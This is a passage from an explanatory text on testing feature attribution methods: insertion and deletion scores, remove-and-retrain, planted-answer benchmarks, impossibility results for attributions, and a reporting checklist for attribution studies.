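Blücher and colleagues combine the two tests into a score called Symmetric Relevance Gain, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Kim and colleagues used the same difference in their ImageNet comparison. Subtraction cancels errors that depend only on how much of the picture is masked. For example, if hiding half the pixels lowers the output by 0.2 whichever pixels they are, the drop doesn't affect the difference, because both tests include a step with half the pixels hidden and both scores fall equally.

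Blücher and colleagues found that combining the separate scores made the rankings of six methods more consistent across fills. Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 fills, using 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as the separate ones. They think the combined score looked more stable in the earlier study because that study left out the fills that remove the most information.

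Subtracting one score from the other can't completely remove the dependence on the baseline. In the linear model, insertion and deletion with the same fill have the same best feature order, so their difference does too. Changing the fill from zeros to twos in the table above still moves $x_2$ from first place to second.

### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to retrain the model on masked inputs, so that the fill appears in its training data. ROAR ("remove and retrain") masks the top-ranked features of every example in both the training and the test data, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls much further than it does after masking random features, the top-ranked features contained useful information. KAR ("keep and retrain") keeps only the top-ranked features and tests how much a new model can learn from them.

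After retraining, the network is used to masked images, so a drop in accuracy is better evidence of lost information. Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, filling the removed pixels with average values. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30% for their spectral method, lower than for any of the others. This supports their method independently of how the original network reacts to masks, though on a different dataset from the ImageNet comparison. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because every method and every amount of masking requires a new model.

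Correlated features can make a correct explanation fail the ROAR test. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that uses one of two highly correlated features and ignores the other. An attribution method correctly gives all the credit to the feature that the model uses. When ROAR removes this feature and trains a new model, the new model learns to use the other one and is almost as accurate, so the test wrongly suggests that the attribution method picked an unimportant feature.

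ROAR therefore measures a property of the data, which is how much information the top-ranked features carry that the rest of the data does not. A retrained model can also stay accurate by learning to use the outline of the masks, as the section on images described. A good ROAR result is some evidence that an explanation identifies the features the original model uses, but a bad result is only weak evidence against the explanation when features are correlated.

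### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model when they already know which features matter. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses images of handwritten digits with a small patch in the top left corner, whose brightness encodes the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Attributions averaged over training images highlighted the patch. A simple edge detector traced the digit instead, which looks more convincing to a person but is incorrect for this network.

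In this example, the patch has a brightness of $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so it is black for the digit 0. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, one of the most common baselines, must then give the patch a score of zero, even though the network uses it. Testing only eights and nines would not reveal this problem, so it helps to include planted features that equal the baseline.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar procedure for text. Researchers insert words that give away the answer, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attributions rank those words near the top. Passing such a test shows that a method can find an obvious shortcut, but real models may combine many weaker clues, which are harder to find.

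### What attributions cannot settle

No choice of baseline makes attributions suitable for every question. Some questions are about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher credit score would lower the predicted risk of default. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a method satisfies completeness and handles additive models one feature at a time, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do, no way of interpreting its attributions is guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

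Two models can give a feature the same attribution even if increasing that feature would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Suppose each model has one feature and returns 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 2. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in both cases. The first model's output rises steadily, so increasing the feature beyond 2 raises the output. The second model's output rises to 3 at the halfway point and then falls to 1, so increasing the feature beyond 2 lowers the output.

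A score of zero can mislead in the same way. In the running model, $f(a,b) = 2a + b + ab$, the baseline $(2,2)$ gives $b$ a score of zero at the input $(3,2)$, yet raising $b$ from 2 to 3 increases the output from 14 to 18. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit, though such values do not prove this in general.

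The theorem requires that at least some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the models are flexible enough to behave differently there. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't. A guarantee that fails in the worst case could still hold for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, in theory and on eight standard datasets. They found that these methods often did worse than simpler ones such as the plain gradient.

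Agreement between several distant baselines doesn't solve this, because many different curves can pass through the same few points. Moving the baseline close to the input helps. With a baseline of 1, the first model's attribution is 0.5 and the second's is −2, so the signs are right. But once the baseline is that close, it is simpler to change the feature, run the model again and repeat this for as many values as the question requires, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

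Attribution still serves its original purpose despite the theorem. The score of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0. It is misleading only when someone uses it to predict the effect of a small change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with the proof checked in Lean. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so a ranking that orders every pair of features cannot match each model and also stay the same across models. Suppose one model uses only the first of two nearly identical columns and another uses only the second. If the ranking stays the same when the lender switches models, it must be wrong about one of them. A better baseline cannot fix this, but a report can show the two columns as tied or group them as described earlier.

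### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for attribution studies. Most of them affect how a reader should interpret the baseline:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output | Which number the scores explain, such as a probability or a raw class score |
| Features | What counts as one feature, and any grouping, rescaling or use of absolute values |
| Baseline | The exact value, or the source and number of background rows |
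| Absence | Fixed, marginal or conditional fill-in |
| Path or sampling | The number of steps or samples |
| Uncertainty | Random seeds, variation between runs and approximation error |
| Tests | A check that the scores depend on the trained model, and measures of accuracy and stability |
| Known problems | Such as correlated features or unrealistic masked inputs |

To test whether attributions depend on the trained model, researchers usually replace its weights with random numbers and compute the attributions again. If they hardly change, they can't be explaining what the model has learned.

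Sarpong and Commey show in one example that a complete report can be short. They describe a credit model with 14 columns, a background of 1,000 training rows, and hidden features filled in from the marginal distribution. They then warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate the joint effect of the two.

Their image example is less complete. It gives the attribution baseline (a blur with a width of 30 pixels) and an insertion score of 0.74, but omits the fill used in the insertion test. The fill strongly affects such scores, so 0.74 is hard to interpret without it. The checklist also has no item for results from a second baseline. The suggested stability measures mostly track how the explanation responds to slight changes in the input, and an explanation can pass those while depending heavily on the baseline.

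Both omissions are easy to correct. A study should name the fill used for masked inputs next to every deletion or insertion score, and give the signs and rankings of the attributions for each baseline it lists. For the refused applicant at the start of this section, it could say in one sentence that late payments contribute most whether the comparison is with a typical approved applicant (20 of 42 points) or a borderline one (10 of 16).
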